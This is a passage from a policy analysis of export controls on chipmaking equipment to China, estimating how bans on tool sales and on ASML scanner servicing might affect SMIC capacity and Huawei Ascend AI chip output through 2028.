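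The two foreign companies' sales to restricted companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. McGuire says their total revenue from China grew by only 50%, but he appears to have misread the committee's report, which gives 50% as the increase in the restricted companies' share of that revenue. If sales to restricted companies more than tripled while their share rose by half, total revenue from China must have more than doubled.

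Part of the increase comes from adding newly restricted companies to the count. YMTC became restricted in December 2022, so the committee counts ASML's sales to it only from then on, which raises the total even if those sales didn't grow. To check for this, the committee also added up sales to every company restricted by February 2025, including sales made before the company was restricted. For the four toolmakers with comparable data, those sales more than doubled from 2022 to 2024.

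The committee concludes that, as the United States listed Chinese companies one at a time, Lam may have moved its sales from listed companies to others that were taking over their role. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The new customers included SwaySure, which the United States did not list until December 2024.

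### The rule of December 2024

McGuire argues that the foreign direct product rule worked quickly, because American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs within three months. His evidence is thin, which matters for proposals to extend the rule to allied countries. The page he cites from the House Select Committee's report deals mainly with ASML and Tokyo Electron, which the rule exempts when they ship from their home countries. The committee describes the decrease as only "possible" and bases this on data through March or April 2025. Sales were still higher than in 2022.

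It offers three explanations: a brief adjustment after several large customers were added to the Entity List, a delay of sales until later in the year, or a lasting slowdown. Stockpiling is a fourth, because a ban will seem to work immediately if customers have just bought all the equipment they can install. Months before the rule existed, ASML already expected Chinese purchases to fall, and China's share of its revenue dropped from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025.

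### Why some cut-offs worked faster

The cut-offs took effect at different speeds mostly because fabs need materials and expert help every day but can use a machine for many years. Jinhua stopped because it lost supplies and engineers, and the first thing YMTC lost was also people. SMIC's listing mostly affected purchases of new machines, and SMIC already had enough machines to keep producing and improving.

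Warning time mattered almost as much. Jinhua had one day's warning, while YMTC had started preparing three years ahead. Buyers of Dutch scanners had six months from when the rule was announced until the last permitted deliveries. Even a month can be enough to stockpile goods that are easy to ship, as Huawei's suppliers did with HBM in December 2024.

Jinhua could not turn to other suppliers in time, but YMTC and SMIC could buy from the Netherlands and Japan. Several industry sources told CSIS that South Korean companies were also helping by replacing American parts and training Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run fabs.

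Bans on a single company can take effect quickly, but they leave its Chinese competitors free to take its place, as Lam's sales suggest. The EUV refusal applied to the whole country, so no Chinese company could buy a machine on another's behalf. It took far longer to have an effect and has lasted much longer.

SMIC today resembles YMTC in 2022 more than Jinhua in 2018, because it has experienced engineers, a large stock of machines and suppliers in US-allied countries. Another ban on American sales alone would therefore probably have little effect on Ascend output in its first year. No Chinese fab has yet lost American, Dutch and Japanese support together, so the six cases don't show what would happen if an established fab did.

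### Whether the controls changed the outcome

Six cases are too few to separate these causes, which also overlap. YMTC lost its American engineers and was added to the Entity List within three months of each other, so nobody can tell which did more damage. Researchers also can't observe how Chinese chipmakers would have done with full access to foreign tools. The closest available comparison is with companies' earlier plans, such as SMIC's capacity targets, but Chinese companies often miss ambitious targets for other reasons.

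People who think the controls mattered little can point to SMIC's 7-nanometer chips, YMTC's recovery and the growth of tool sales. CSIS adds that China came to dominate solar cells without facing any American controls on the equipment to make them, while its chip equipment industry remains far behind. It also cites a 2024 review by the investment research firm Bernstein Research, which found that technical and market complexity predicted China's progress toward self-sufficiency in each part of the chip industry better than export controls did. But governments aim controls at the technologies hardest to copy, so progress in those areas would probably be slow even without controls.

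McGuire argues that the controls have widened the gap between China's most advanced logic production and that of the leaders, by his count from two generations in 2019 to three in 2025. CSIS concluded in 2023 that the gap had shrunk. They measured it at different times, and the number of generations changes whenever either side starts a new process.

SMIC's lag in years behind the leading chipmakers is a steadier measure. The leaders brought 16- and 14-nanometer chips to market in the mid-2010s, and SMIC followed in 2019, about four years later. TSMC began mass production at 7 nanometers in 2018, and SMIC had a 7-nanometer phone chip on sale in 2023, five years later. TSMC has sold 5-nanometer chips since 2020, and after six years SMIC has not matched their density. If SMIC's N+4 process matches it in late 2028, when Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to use that process, the lag will be about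 eight years.

The delay thus grew most at 5 nanometers, the first node that no major chipmaker had mass-produced without EUV when CSIS wrote in 2023. It barely changed at 7 nanometers, where TSMC had started out with the same kind of scanners as SMIC. This suggests that the 2019 refusal of EUV held back the quality of Ascend's logic dies more than the later restrictions on other tools did. The pattern is much weaker evidence that the controls limited the number of dies, since SMIC kept adding capacity at the node it could already make.

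## Banning sales of more tools to all of China

Several proposals would block sales of more kinds of tool to every buyer in China, as the Dutch government already does with EUV machines. A sales ban can only prevent growth in chip production, so its effect on Ascend output would depend on which tools it covered and whether Huawei needed the extra wafers those tools would have made possible.

### Four designs for a ban

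The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended a countrywide ban on all equipment that can process 300-millimeter wafers and on other "chokepoint" tools that BIS now restricts only for certain fabs. McGuire endorsed both ideas and identified the chokepoint tools as those under codes 3B993 and 3B994 of the American export regulations. Fedasiuk and Torres would instead set technical thresholds for lithography machines. McGuire and the committee would also add many more companies to the Entity List.

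| Design | Sales it would stop | What Chinese fabs could still buy | What officials would have to check | Effect on older chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 mm tools | Nearly all foreign machines for a new advanced fab | Tools for smaller wafers; Chinese tools | Wafer size | Very large |
| Chokepoint tools | DUV scanners and other listed tools | Basic tools not on the list | Export codes that sellers already use | Large, because older fabs need many of the same tools |
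| Technical thresholds | Scanners precise enough for advanced chips | Less precise scanners; parts, unless the rule covers them | Specifications, including later upgrades | Depends on the threshold |
| Longer Entity List | All tools, but only for named companies | Anything an unlisted company can order | Who owns each fab and where tools go after delivery | Small outside the listed companies |

Fabs make advanced chips only on 300-millimeter wafers, according to McGuire, so a ban on all tools for wafers of that size would cover every machine used to make advanced chips, including those that seem basic. It would also cover most equipment for chips at 90 nanometers and below. McGuire thinks a fab with only Chinese equipment probably couldn't make chips more advanced than 90 nanometers, so the ban would cover roughly the equipment China can't yet supply itself.

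He sees the effect on older chips as a benefit. China made 34% of the world's 28-nanometer and older chips in 2023, and he cites a forecast of 47% for 2027. But in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) thought it was too late to stop this growth, because China had already built so much capacity and its own tools were good enough for older processes. If they are right, the ban would cost foreign toolmakers much of their $38 billion a year in Chinese revenue while doing little to limit China's production of older chips.

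A ban on chokepoint tools would be easier to introduce, because BIS has already defined them and exporters already classify their products by code. Its scope is less clear for lithography. McGuire says the two codes include all DUV machines, while the committee's recommendation mentions only immersion scanners. Congress is considering the narrower version in the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), which was part of the Senate's defense bill by November 2026. The act would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous essay by an engineer who reports 30 years of work in lithography.

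Fedasiuk and Torres want regulators to judge a scanner by measurable properties such as its wavelength, lens aperture and how accurately it aligns one layer with another. Officials would not need to guess what a buyer intends, and fabs could still import machines that are unsuitable for advanced chips. But Fedasiuk and Torres also report that Chinese fabs have upgraded legally imported scanners to make better chips. A threshold based on these properties would therefore have to cover what a scanner could do after an upgrade, which is harder to measure than what it does when it leaves the factory.

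Chinese buyers might also import the parts of a restricted scanner separately and assemble them. Fedasiuk and Torres accept this risk but think it is secondary, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder and slower than buying one. They would restrict complete machines first and vital parts later.

A longer Entity List would do the least damage to ordinary trade. From 2022 to 2024, four of the five largest toolmakers earned 45% of their Chinese revenue from companies that the United States had restricted by 2025, according to the committee. Even a total ban on sales to those companies would have left more than half of the toolmakers' Chinese sales unaffected. McGuire would add every fab connected to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT or Huawei, and all Chinese toolmakers. One of his examples is GTX Semiconductor, which he says was set up to buy for ICRD, a listed research center.

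GTX also shows why a list is weak: Chinese companies can create new buyers faster than officials can name them. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* recommends monthly updates and repeated inspections, but it also advises regulators to treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because a fab can move a tool after the inspectors leave. The committee would let toolmakers sell only to the final user and would require location tracking on the tools they may still sell. Tracking could reveal that a machine had moved, but not that a fab had started using it for different chips.

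### Dry scanners as a substitute

A ban that covered only immersion scanners would still let China buy dry ones. Chinese customers bought more than half of the dry scanners ASML sold in both 2023 and 2024, according to the committee. SemiAnalysis argued in 2023 that these machines could also make 7-nanometer chips, at a higher cost.

By the Rayleigh criterion, the finest pitch the best dry scanners can print in one exposure is 2 × 0.25 × 193 / 0.93, or about 104 nanometers. Double patterning reduces this to 52 nanometers and quadruple patterning to 26. Quadruple patterning is therefore fine enough for the 40-nanometer pitch of TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which requires a k₁ of 0.385 by SemiAnalysis's calculation, and for the 32.5-nanometer pitch of SMIC's N+3, which requires a k₁ of 0.31. Both values are above the minimum k₁ of 0.25.

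The extra cost comes from layers that are easier to print with immersion. A dry scanner would need quadruple patterning for the two N+3 metal layers that SMIC now makes with double patterning. It would also need double patterning for layers with pitches between about 71 and 104 nanometers, which an immersion scanner can in theory print in one exposure. Each change adds etching and deposition steps that can spoil a wafer. SemiAnalysis thought a government could afford the expense, but did not estimate how many dies would work. The calculation also covers only parallel lines. The fab would need more exposures to cut the lines and connect them to other layers.

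Resolution alone is therefore a poor threshold for an export rule. Even an older type of DUV scanner, with a wavelength of 248 nanometers and the same aperture, could print a 40-nanometer pitch with quadruple patterning at a k₁ of 0.30. A rule that excluded every machine theoretically able to print 7-nanometer lines would stop sales of scanners designed for much older chips. Alignment accuracy is a better way to distinguish advanced scanners from older ones. Nikon's first DUV scanner, from 1988, could eventually align layers to within 100 nanometers, compared with about 1.5 nanometers for an ASML immersion scanner from 2022. SemiAnalysis recommended a limit on alignment accuracy, but neither it nor Fedasiuk and Torres proposed a number.

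Dry scanners would matter to Ascend production only if China ran short of immersion scanners for advanced chips. A shortage is unlikely soon if China's existing immersion scanners keep working.

### From the rule to the finished chip

A sales ban would affect chip output only after several delays:

time until the first missing chip = notice + uninstalled stock + installation + time from wafer to chip

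Notice is the time between the announcement and the last legal delivery, which was about six months for the Dutch rule of 2023. After that delivery, the fab can keep expanding until it has installed all the tools it has in storage. Even then, production would not immediately fall below what it would have been without the ban, because newly delivered tools would also have taken time to install and test (three months, as an illustrative figure).

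The last delay is the time it takes to turn a wafer into a chip. A wafer spends about four months in the fab, and packaging and testing would bring the total to roughly five months, the same lag that Epoch AI assumes for memory wafers.

If the ban took effect without notice and Chinese chipmakers had no spare tools, chip output would start to fall below what it would otherwise have been after about eight months. With six months' notice and enough tools in stock for another year of expansion, this would take 26 months from the announcement. There is no public count of uninstalled tools, and stocks probably vary a lot by type of tool. Chinese buyers can also use the notice period to buy more, as they did in 2023.

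### Freezing SMIC at 60,000 wafers a month

Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. Suppose that SMIC has no tools left in stock and a ban holds capacity at 60,000 from the end of 2026. Suppose also that without the ban, capacity would have grown steadily to 80,000 by the end of 2027, averaging 70,000 over the year. SMIC would then start 720,000 wafers in 2027 instead of 840,000, or 14% fewer. Because of the five-month lag, only about 41,000 of the 120,000 missing wafers would have become finished chips by the end of 2027.

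In the earlier middle yield case (0.26 defects per square centimeter), a wafer produces roughly 20 finished Ascend 950s after packaging losses. If all 120,000 missing wafers would otherwise have gone to Ascend, Huawei would lose 2.4 million chips, more than its expected output for 2026. But the remaining 720,000 wafers would still be enough for almost 15 million. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend to need at most 20,000 wafers a month, a third of SMIC's frozen capacity.

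Whether output falls depends on Huawei's share of the wafers and its supply of memory. The table shows how many chips Huawei could make from a year's wafer starts with two hypothetical supplies of memory. It assumes that Huawei would get 10% of SMIC's advanced wafers without a ban.

| SMIC's wafer starts in 2027 | Huawei's share for Ascend | Chips, with memory for 1.2 million | Chips, with memory for 2 million |
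|---|---|---|---|
| 840,000 (no ban) | 10% | 1.2 million | 1.71 million |
| 720,000 (frozen) | 10% | 1.2 million | 1.47 million |
| 720,000 (frozen) | 11.7% | 1.2 million | 1.71 million |

When memory is the scarcest supply, the freeze doesn't change output. When logic is scarcest, output falls by 14%, the same proportion as SMIC's wafer starts, but a rise of less than two percentage points in Huawei's share of the wafers would make up the whole loss. The Chinese authorities could arrange this, since central and local governments have helped decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Huawei could also make fewer phone chips and use those wafers for AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that other Chinese phone makers, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still have their chips made at TSMC, so China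 doesn't depend on SMIC for all its phones.

China would then make fewer chips for phones and for rival AI chip designers such as Cambricon. Its total AI computing power might still fall, even if the number of Ascend chips did not.

### How much capacity SMIC really has

The example depends on the forecast of 60,000 wafers, which other sources contradict. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put China's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers and its goal at 100,000 within one to two years. The bank UBS estimated capacity of 30,000–50,000 wafers a month for all chips at 28 nanometers and below. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* infers that SMIC's 7-nanometer lines make considerably fewer.

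The lower figure, 20,000 wafers a month, fits better with the shortage of 7-nanometer capacity that Liang and Li describe. In the middle yield case, 1.5 million Ascends and 30 million Huawei phones would take about 221,000 wafers a year, or 18,000 a month. That would use most of SMIC's capacity if it were 20,000 wafers a month, but less than a third if it were 60,000. The shortage could also mean that SMIC has more capacity but far fewer of its dies work.

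A freeze at 20,000 wafers a month would be much more serious than one at 60,000, because SMIC could start only 240,000 wafers a year. In the middle yield case, 2 million Ascend 950s would take 98,000 of them, which Huawei could probably get if wafers were diverted from phones and other customers. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, the same chips would take 258,000 wafers, more than SMIC could make. Logic production would then limit Ascend output however the government divided the wafers.

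SMIC would also not be the only source of chips. Hua Hong has new 7-nanometer production, and two companies linked to Huawei are building pilot lines, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Moving scanners from older fabs

Even under a ban on sales, SMIC could also expand by taking scanners from fabs that make older chips. SemiAnalysis noted in 2023 that SMIC already had more than 100 DUV machines, and estimated that by reassigning them it could make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers.

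In the frozen example, SMIC needs another 20,000 wafers a month to return to its planned 80,000. At 60 immersion passes per wafer, that is 14.4 million passes a year, which nine scanners could make at the speed assumed earlier. @lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are operating in China. If SMIC could move nine of them and had the other tools it needed, capacity would reach 80,000 wafers a month and the sales ban would not reduce Ascend production.

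Moving scanners to advanced production would reduce output at older fabs. Older chips need fewer immersion passes, so each scanner supports more wafers. If a 28-nanometer wafer needs a quarter as many passes, for example, China would give up as many as 80,000 older wafers a month to gain 20,000 advanced ones. James reported that SMIC's fabs are nearly full, so SMIC has few idle machines to move. But the Chinese government could accept the loss of older chips if it gave AI chips priority, and it could also take scanners from other companies.

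The other tools are a bigger obstacle. Gartner's Wang estimated that equipment costs $160 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, so a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would require about $3.2 billion of equipment. At the prices Fedasiuk and Torres assume, nine scanners account for only $500–700 million of that. SMIC would have to find roughly $2.5 billion of etching, deposition, cleaning, inspection and other machines. It could take some of these from older fabs too, but an old line would not have the right mix of tools for multipatterning.

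### Which tools would run out first

A ban on immersion scanners alone would restrict a tool that China already has more of than it needs for its planned output of Ascend dies. A ban on etching, deposition and inspection machines would be more likely to stop SMIC's growth in the near term, if China could not make substitutes.

Chinese companies already make some of these tools. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts their share of the world market in 2025 at 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools, 9.8% for deposition tools and 12.6% for machines that polish wafers flat, but only 0.2% for lithography tools. If Chinese toolmakers sell almost entirely at home and China buys about 40% of the world's tools, 10% of the world market is about a quarter of Chinese demand. A ban would still leave much of that demand unmet, but these companies would have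 existing products to expand. Their share of the deposition market grew by 2.4 percentage points in 2025.

These averages combine easy and difficult machines. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* expected AMEC, the Shanghai toolmaker, to take over the market for mature etching machines whatever Western governments did, but only Lam and Tokyo Electron could make the low-temperature etching machines that the newest NAND memory requires. The paper recommended letting foreign companies sell the easy tools and working with allies to restrict the harder ones. SMIC would probably first run short of machines for the most precise etching and deposition steps of multipatterning, where Chinese machines that work well on older chips may not be accurate enough.

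A shortage of inspection tools would lower SMIC's yield rather than its capacity. McGuire says the five largest toolmakers have 100% of the market for inspection and measuring tools, though this is probably true only of advanced tools. A fab with too few of them can keep processing wafers, but it finds the causes of defects more slowly. If the shortage left SMIC's newest lines with 0.35 defects per square centimeter instead of 0.26, the yield of Ascend 950 dies would fall from 35% to 25%, and each wafer would supply 30% fewer chips. That is about twice the proportional loss in the 60,000-wafer freeze, and no one outside SMIC could detect it from the capacity figures.

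The committee would also ban consumables, the materials a fab uses up. Photoresist, the clearest example, comes mostly from a handful of Japanese companies, and SemiAnalysis argued that Japan could shut down any country's chipmaking by stopping shipments. A fab needs photoresist for every exposure, so a ban would reduce existing output, not just limit expansion, as soon as stocks ran out. But fabs use the same chemicals to make many older chips, so a ban could hurt ordinary chipmaking as suddenly as it hurt Ascend production.

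### Whether a ban could work within two years

A broad ban is most likely to have an effect by the end of 2028 if SMIC's capacity is close to Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month. By Wang's estimate, China would then need about $13 billion more equipment to reach its goal of 100,000, and a ban in early 2027 would interrupt most of that expansion. Huawei should also need more logic silicon, because Epoch AI expects memory to become less scarce and the Ascend 960 to need more silicon than the 950. If each 960 had twice as much logic silicon as the 950, 2 million chips would take at least 196,000 wafers a year in the middle yield case, more than four-fifths of the 240,000 SMIC could make with its capacity frozen at 20,000 a month.

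Prices give some support to this view. The price of the 950PR has risen by about a third in 2026, even though the chip probably doesn't use HBM. A shortage of logic dies could explain the increase, but so could packaging problems or strong demand.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* went furthest, predicting that if the United States required licenses for tools with any American content, China's expansion could stop immediately and its existing fabs would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months." But that proposal covered servicing as well as sales, and losing servicing is the more likely reason existing fabs would fail so quickly. A ban on sales alone might therefore stop only the expansion, and only after fabs had installed the tools they already own.

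If Patel and colleagues are right about SMIC, the ban is less likely to have an effect within two years. If capacity were frozen at 60,000 wafers a month, Huawei could make several times its 2026 output with a third of it, so memory would probably run short before wafers did. Tools already in stock could also delay the freeze into 2028, and the government could give Huawei wafers that other companies would have used.

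@lithos_graphein adds that a ban on all immersion scanners could eventually help China make its own, because Chinese fabs have little reason to try an unproven domestic scanner while they can buy from ASML. @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's machines as good as ASML's, but notes that even Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs. This is a plausible drawback of a ban, but it would hardly change output by 2028. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026), Chinese toolmakers were aiming for only five DUV scanners a year, compared with about 130 machines at ASML.

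A ban on immersion scanners alone would probably not reduce Ascend output by the end of 2028. A ban on all 300-millimeter tools could reduce it, but probably only if SMIC's advanced capacity or yields are much lower than Patel and colleagues assumed. Even then, Chinese phone makers and Huawei's smaller rivals would probably lose wafers first.

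## Cutting off servicing and spare parts

Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban could push the output of logic dies below today's level. ASML still services most of its scanners in China. Current rules let it perform basic maintenance but not upgrades that would greatly improve a machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting.

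### What keeps a scanner running

An immersion scanner has to line up each exposure with the layer below to within a few nanometers, thousands of times a day, while some of its parts wear out. Its argon fluoride laser produces each pulse of light by sending an electrical discharge through a gas. The discharges erode the electrodes and contaminate the gas, so technicians have to refill the gas regularly and occasionally replace the whole chamber. The ultraviolet light also degrades the optics. The stages that carry the wafers drift as they wear and warm up, and a bubble or particle in the water under the lens can cause a defect in the printed pattern.

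After replacing a major part, engineers measure the machine's new errors and correct for them in its software. They also have to match the scanners to one another, because a wafer may go through one machine for one layer and another for the next. On ASML's NXT:1980i, the resulting misalignment should be no more than 2.5 nanometers, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). A scanner whose misalignment grows to 5 nanometers can still make many older chips but is little use for multipatterning at 7 nanometers.

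The table shows where these parts and skills normally come from. Most of the alternatives are ones Tom's Hardware describes.

| What the scanner needs | Usual source | Alternative for Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Laser chambers and laser optics | Cymer, an American company that ASML owns | A replacement laser from Gigaphoton of Japan, if Japan allowed it |
| Lens elements | Zeiss, in Germany | Optical parts from the secondary market |
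| Wafer stages and sensors | ASML and its suppliers | Parts from scanners dismantled outside China |
| Control systems and software | ASML | Secondhand control systems, without ASML's software support |
| Maintenance and calibration | ASML's engineers | Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists |

The laser is probably the hardest of these to do without, because it wears out on every machine and few companies make them. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends that the United States and its allies control several components, including light sources for immersion scanners.

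ASML already works under a partial ban on parts. In 2024, then-chief executive Peter Wennink said the company could service a limited number of restricted systems in China, "but not with U.S. content," according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. SMIC still brought its N+3 process into production in 2025, so losing American parts for some scanners didn't stop its progress. However, SMIC may have had spare parts in stock, and ASML's engineers were still there to help.

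### How many scanners China has

The Center for Technology & Statecraft, a research group, counted 343 immersion scanners that ASML delivered to China from 2012 to early 2026, according to WinFuture. About 270 are NXT:1980i machines, 22 are the newer NXT:2050i and six are the NXT:2000i. Nobody outside the industry knows how many still work. @lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 are in operation and values them at more than $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each.

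A much larger figure, about 1,400, counts ASML machines of every kind, including many that can't print advanced chips. A 2023 report that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was based on a mistranslation. ASML told Tom's Hardware that it aimed to be able to build 600 a year for the whole world (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*, 2023).

The fleet is also fairly new. The center estimates that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, so more than half of the 343 are at most three years old. Newer machines should need fewer major repairs at first. But some may still be in storage, and installing a scanner takes the same expertise as repairing one. If a servicing ban also covered installation, it could make China's stockpile much less useful and shorten the delay before a sales ban had an effect.

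### The claim that the fleet would degrade within a year

The best-known estimate of how fast a ban would work comes from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It predicted that without regular maintenance, China's fleet of immersion lithography machines would "significantly degrade" in a year. The paper bases this on one unnamed expert in chip manufacturing, who said that ASML needs to service its tools about every six months. It gives no failure rates and doesn't define "significantly."

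If the expert is right, a scanner would miss about two services in the first year of a ban. But a service interval shows only how often ASML prefers to do the work. A machine might drift out of tolerance soon after a missed service, or it might run for years while gradually losing speed and accuracy. CNAS also says that ASML's servicing could extend a machine's life to 30 years, but not how long a machine would last without servicing.

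The other half of the argument is that only ASML can do this work. McGuire largely shares this view, but ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. According to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), he said at a November 2026 event that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, somebody would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers, and that the fabs using their machines were still running normally.

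Fouquet has a commercial reason to oppose a ban. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought ASML €5.62 billion worldwide in 2023, and the company expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). But his account fits what happened at YMTC, which recovered after American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in 2022.

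YMTC is only a partial test of a servicing ban on scanners, though. The Americans supplied machines for etching, deposition and inspection, while ASML could still support YMTC's scanners. Lithography is also the area where Chinese toolmakers have the least experience, so local engineers have had fewer chances to learn how to service scanners. YMTC's recovery makes a rapid collapse of Chinese fabs less likely, but it doesn't show how long a 7-nanometer scanner would stay accurate without servicing.

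### What Chinese fabs already do without ASML

Chinese fabs, including SMIC's, have already upgraded some NXT scanners without ASML's help, according to Tom's Hardware. They buy wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems on the secondary market. Some parts come from machines dismantled abroad, others from suppliers whose legal position is unclear. Independent engineers install and calibrate them. The upgrades are meant to improve alignment and speed, but the same work can restore performance lost to age.

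These upgrades contradict the claim that only ASML can do specialized work on the machines. They don't prove that independent engineers could maintain all the machines, because ASML has still been doing the basic maintenance. An outside team that can install a better wafer stage in a working scanner may not be able to find an intermittent fault in a failing one, and it would have to find such faults across hundreds of machines in many cities.

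CNAS expects a shortage of engineers to be one of the main effects of a ban. China has a limited number of top lithography engineers, and they would have to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. This could plausibly slow the development of new machines even if the existing ones kept running. China could ease the shortage by hiring former ASML employees or by making the least important fabs wait for repairs.

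Fabs could also strip some scanners to repair others. Suppose 20 of 100 scanners fail in half a year: five with a broken laser, five with a broken lens, five with a broken stage and five with a broken control system. The five with broken lasers still have good lenses, stages and control systems, which is enough to repair the other 15, so China loses five scanners instead of 20. But if all 20 have broken lasers, stripping them repairs none. A ban would therefore do the most damage through parts that wear out on every machine, provided China had no other source for them.

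Such a ban would have to cover parts sold separately as well as visits from engineers. After ASML was criticized for selling DUV equipment to a Chinese company with military ties, Judith Huismans of the research institute RAND Europe said the Dutch government had no control over "this export of parts" and suggested that governments consider controls on them (Martindale, *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*). Customs officers would find these controls harder to enforce than a ban on whole scanners, because a sensor is much easier to hide or relabel than a machine that weighs many tons.

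### When logic would run short

A servicing ban would reduce Ascend output only once Huawei had fewer logic dies than it had memory for. The timing would depend on how fast the scanners failed and how many spare wafers Huawei had at the start.

Suppose that governments ban both sales and servicing when China has 343 working scanners, and that the same share of the remaining machines fails every half-year. Suppose also that every fab loses scanners at this rate, can't get replacements from other fabs, and processes fewer wafers in proportion. If L is the number of chips a year that Huawei's wafers could supply at the start, M is the number its memory could supply and d is the share of scanners lost each half-year, then logic falls below memory after

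half-years = ln(L ÷ M) ÷ −ln(1 − d)

In the middle yield case, Huawei could make about 4.9 million Ascend 950s a year with 20,000 wafers a month, or 2.4 million with 10,000. Making 20,000 wafers a month would take a third of SMIC's advanced capacity by Patel and colleagues' forecast, or all of it by Nikkei's figure. The table assumes a constant supply of memory, enough for 2 million chips a year.

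| Scanners lost each half-year | Scanners left after two years | Logic runs short, starting from 20,000 wafers a month | Logic runs short, starting from 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 279 | after 8.7 years | after 2 years |
| 10% | 225 | after 4.2 years | after 1 year |
| 20% | 140 | after 2 years | after 5 months |
| 30% | 82 | after 1.3 years | after 3 months |

The loss rates are hypothetical, but 20% is a reasonable reading of CNAS's claim, because it would leave China with 36% fewer scanners after a year. At that rate, Ascend output still wouldn't fall for two years if Huawei started with 20,000 wafers a month. If it started with 10,000, logic would run short within half a year, and a year after that Huawei could make about 1.3 million chips instead of 2 million. In both cases, finished chips would lag the wafers by up to five months.

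If stripping machines for parts reduced the losses from 20% to 5%, as in the earlier example, Huawei would run short of logic after almost nine years instead of two. Growth in memory supply would bring the shortage forward. With enough memory for 4 million chips a year, Huawei would run short of logic as soon in the 20,000-wafer case as it does in the 10,000-wafer case with memory for 2 million.

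The assumption that fabs can't share scanners matters even more. Nine scanners are enough to print 20,000 wafers a month. If China could move any working scanner to SMIC's advanced lines, SMIC could keep up that output for about eight years, the time it would take a fleet of 343 to shrink to nine if it lost 20% every half-year. Makers of memory and older chips would lose most of their scanners long before that. But moving a scanner means taking it apart, reassembling it and recalibrating it, and a servicing ban would remove the people who do that best. China could probably move some machines, though more slowly and with more failures than with ASML's help.

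Like a shortage of inspection tools, poor maintenance could also lower the yield, because scanners that still run but align layers less accurately would spoil more dies. If poor maintenance raised the effective defect density from 0.26 to 0.5 per square centimeter, Huawei would lose about 60% of its good Ascend 950 dies even if every scanner kept running. Lower yield is the most plausible way for a ban to have a large effect within a year, though China could respond by using its best-maintained scanners for the most demanding layers and the others for coarser ones.

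A ban on servicing is therefore more likely than a ban on scanner sales to reduce Ascend output by the end of 2028, but CNAS's estimate of one year seems closer to the fast end of the range than the middle. More than half of the scanners are new, independent engineers already work on some of them, and Ascend production needs only a small share of them. The effect would be faster mainly if SMIC has little spare capacity or if the scanners' alignment gets worse quickly.

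### Whether a ban would hand China the technology

@lithos_graphein argues that a servicing ban would help China far more than it would hurt it. ASML's staff currently maintain the scanners, and Chinese toolmakers can't get full access to the machines. If ASML had to leave, the Shanghai toolmaker Aishengna could take over the servicing and study the machines part by part.

@lithos_graphein considers the hardware a smaller loss than the data it produces. Working scanners generate data about their own behavior that even the fabs can't see, and ASML uses it to find problems and improve the next model. A Chinese company with the same data could learn how to develop a competitive scanner, which it could not learn from a machine that was switched off. China could then expand its production of advanced chips without Western lithography, and the export controls would no longer matter. Fouquet partly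 agrees, saying that maintenance lets ASML know exactly what state its machines are in, and that it would lose "control" of them if it left.

This argument is incomplete because owning the scanners doesn't give access to their data. The fabs have owned them for years without seeing the data, so a new servicing company would first have to get past ASML's software protections. That may be possible if the company has full physical access to the scanners and doesn't have to worry about losing ASML's support. Even then, its engineers would need to understand what the measurements mean and build parts precise enough to make use of them.

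Chinese companies can also study the hardware already, even without a ban. Independent engineers are replacing stages and control systems, and Patel and colleagues say Huawei bought foreign tools partly to copy them. A ban would give engineers more machines to study and a much stronger reason to study them.

Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues the opposite, that American and allied servicing is speeding up China's progress toward its own immersion scanners. This is plausible, because a fab that is trying out a Chinese scanner needs reliable foreign ones to print the other layers and to provide a standard for comparison. If ASML keeps those machines in good order, the fab is freer to experiment. CNAS's point about scarce engineers supports the same conclusion, since engineers who are busy repairing old ASML machines can't work on new Chinese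 ones.

@lithos_graphein expects repairing scanners to teach Chinese engineers how to build them, while CNAS expects the repairs to take engineers away from that work. A ban could do both, slowing scanner development for the first year or two and speeding it up later.

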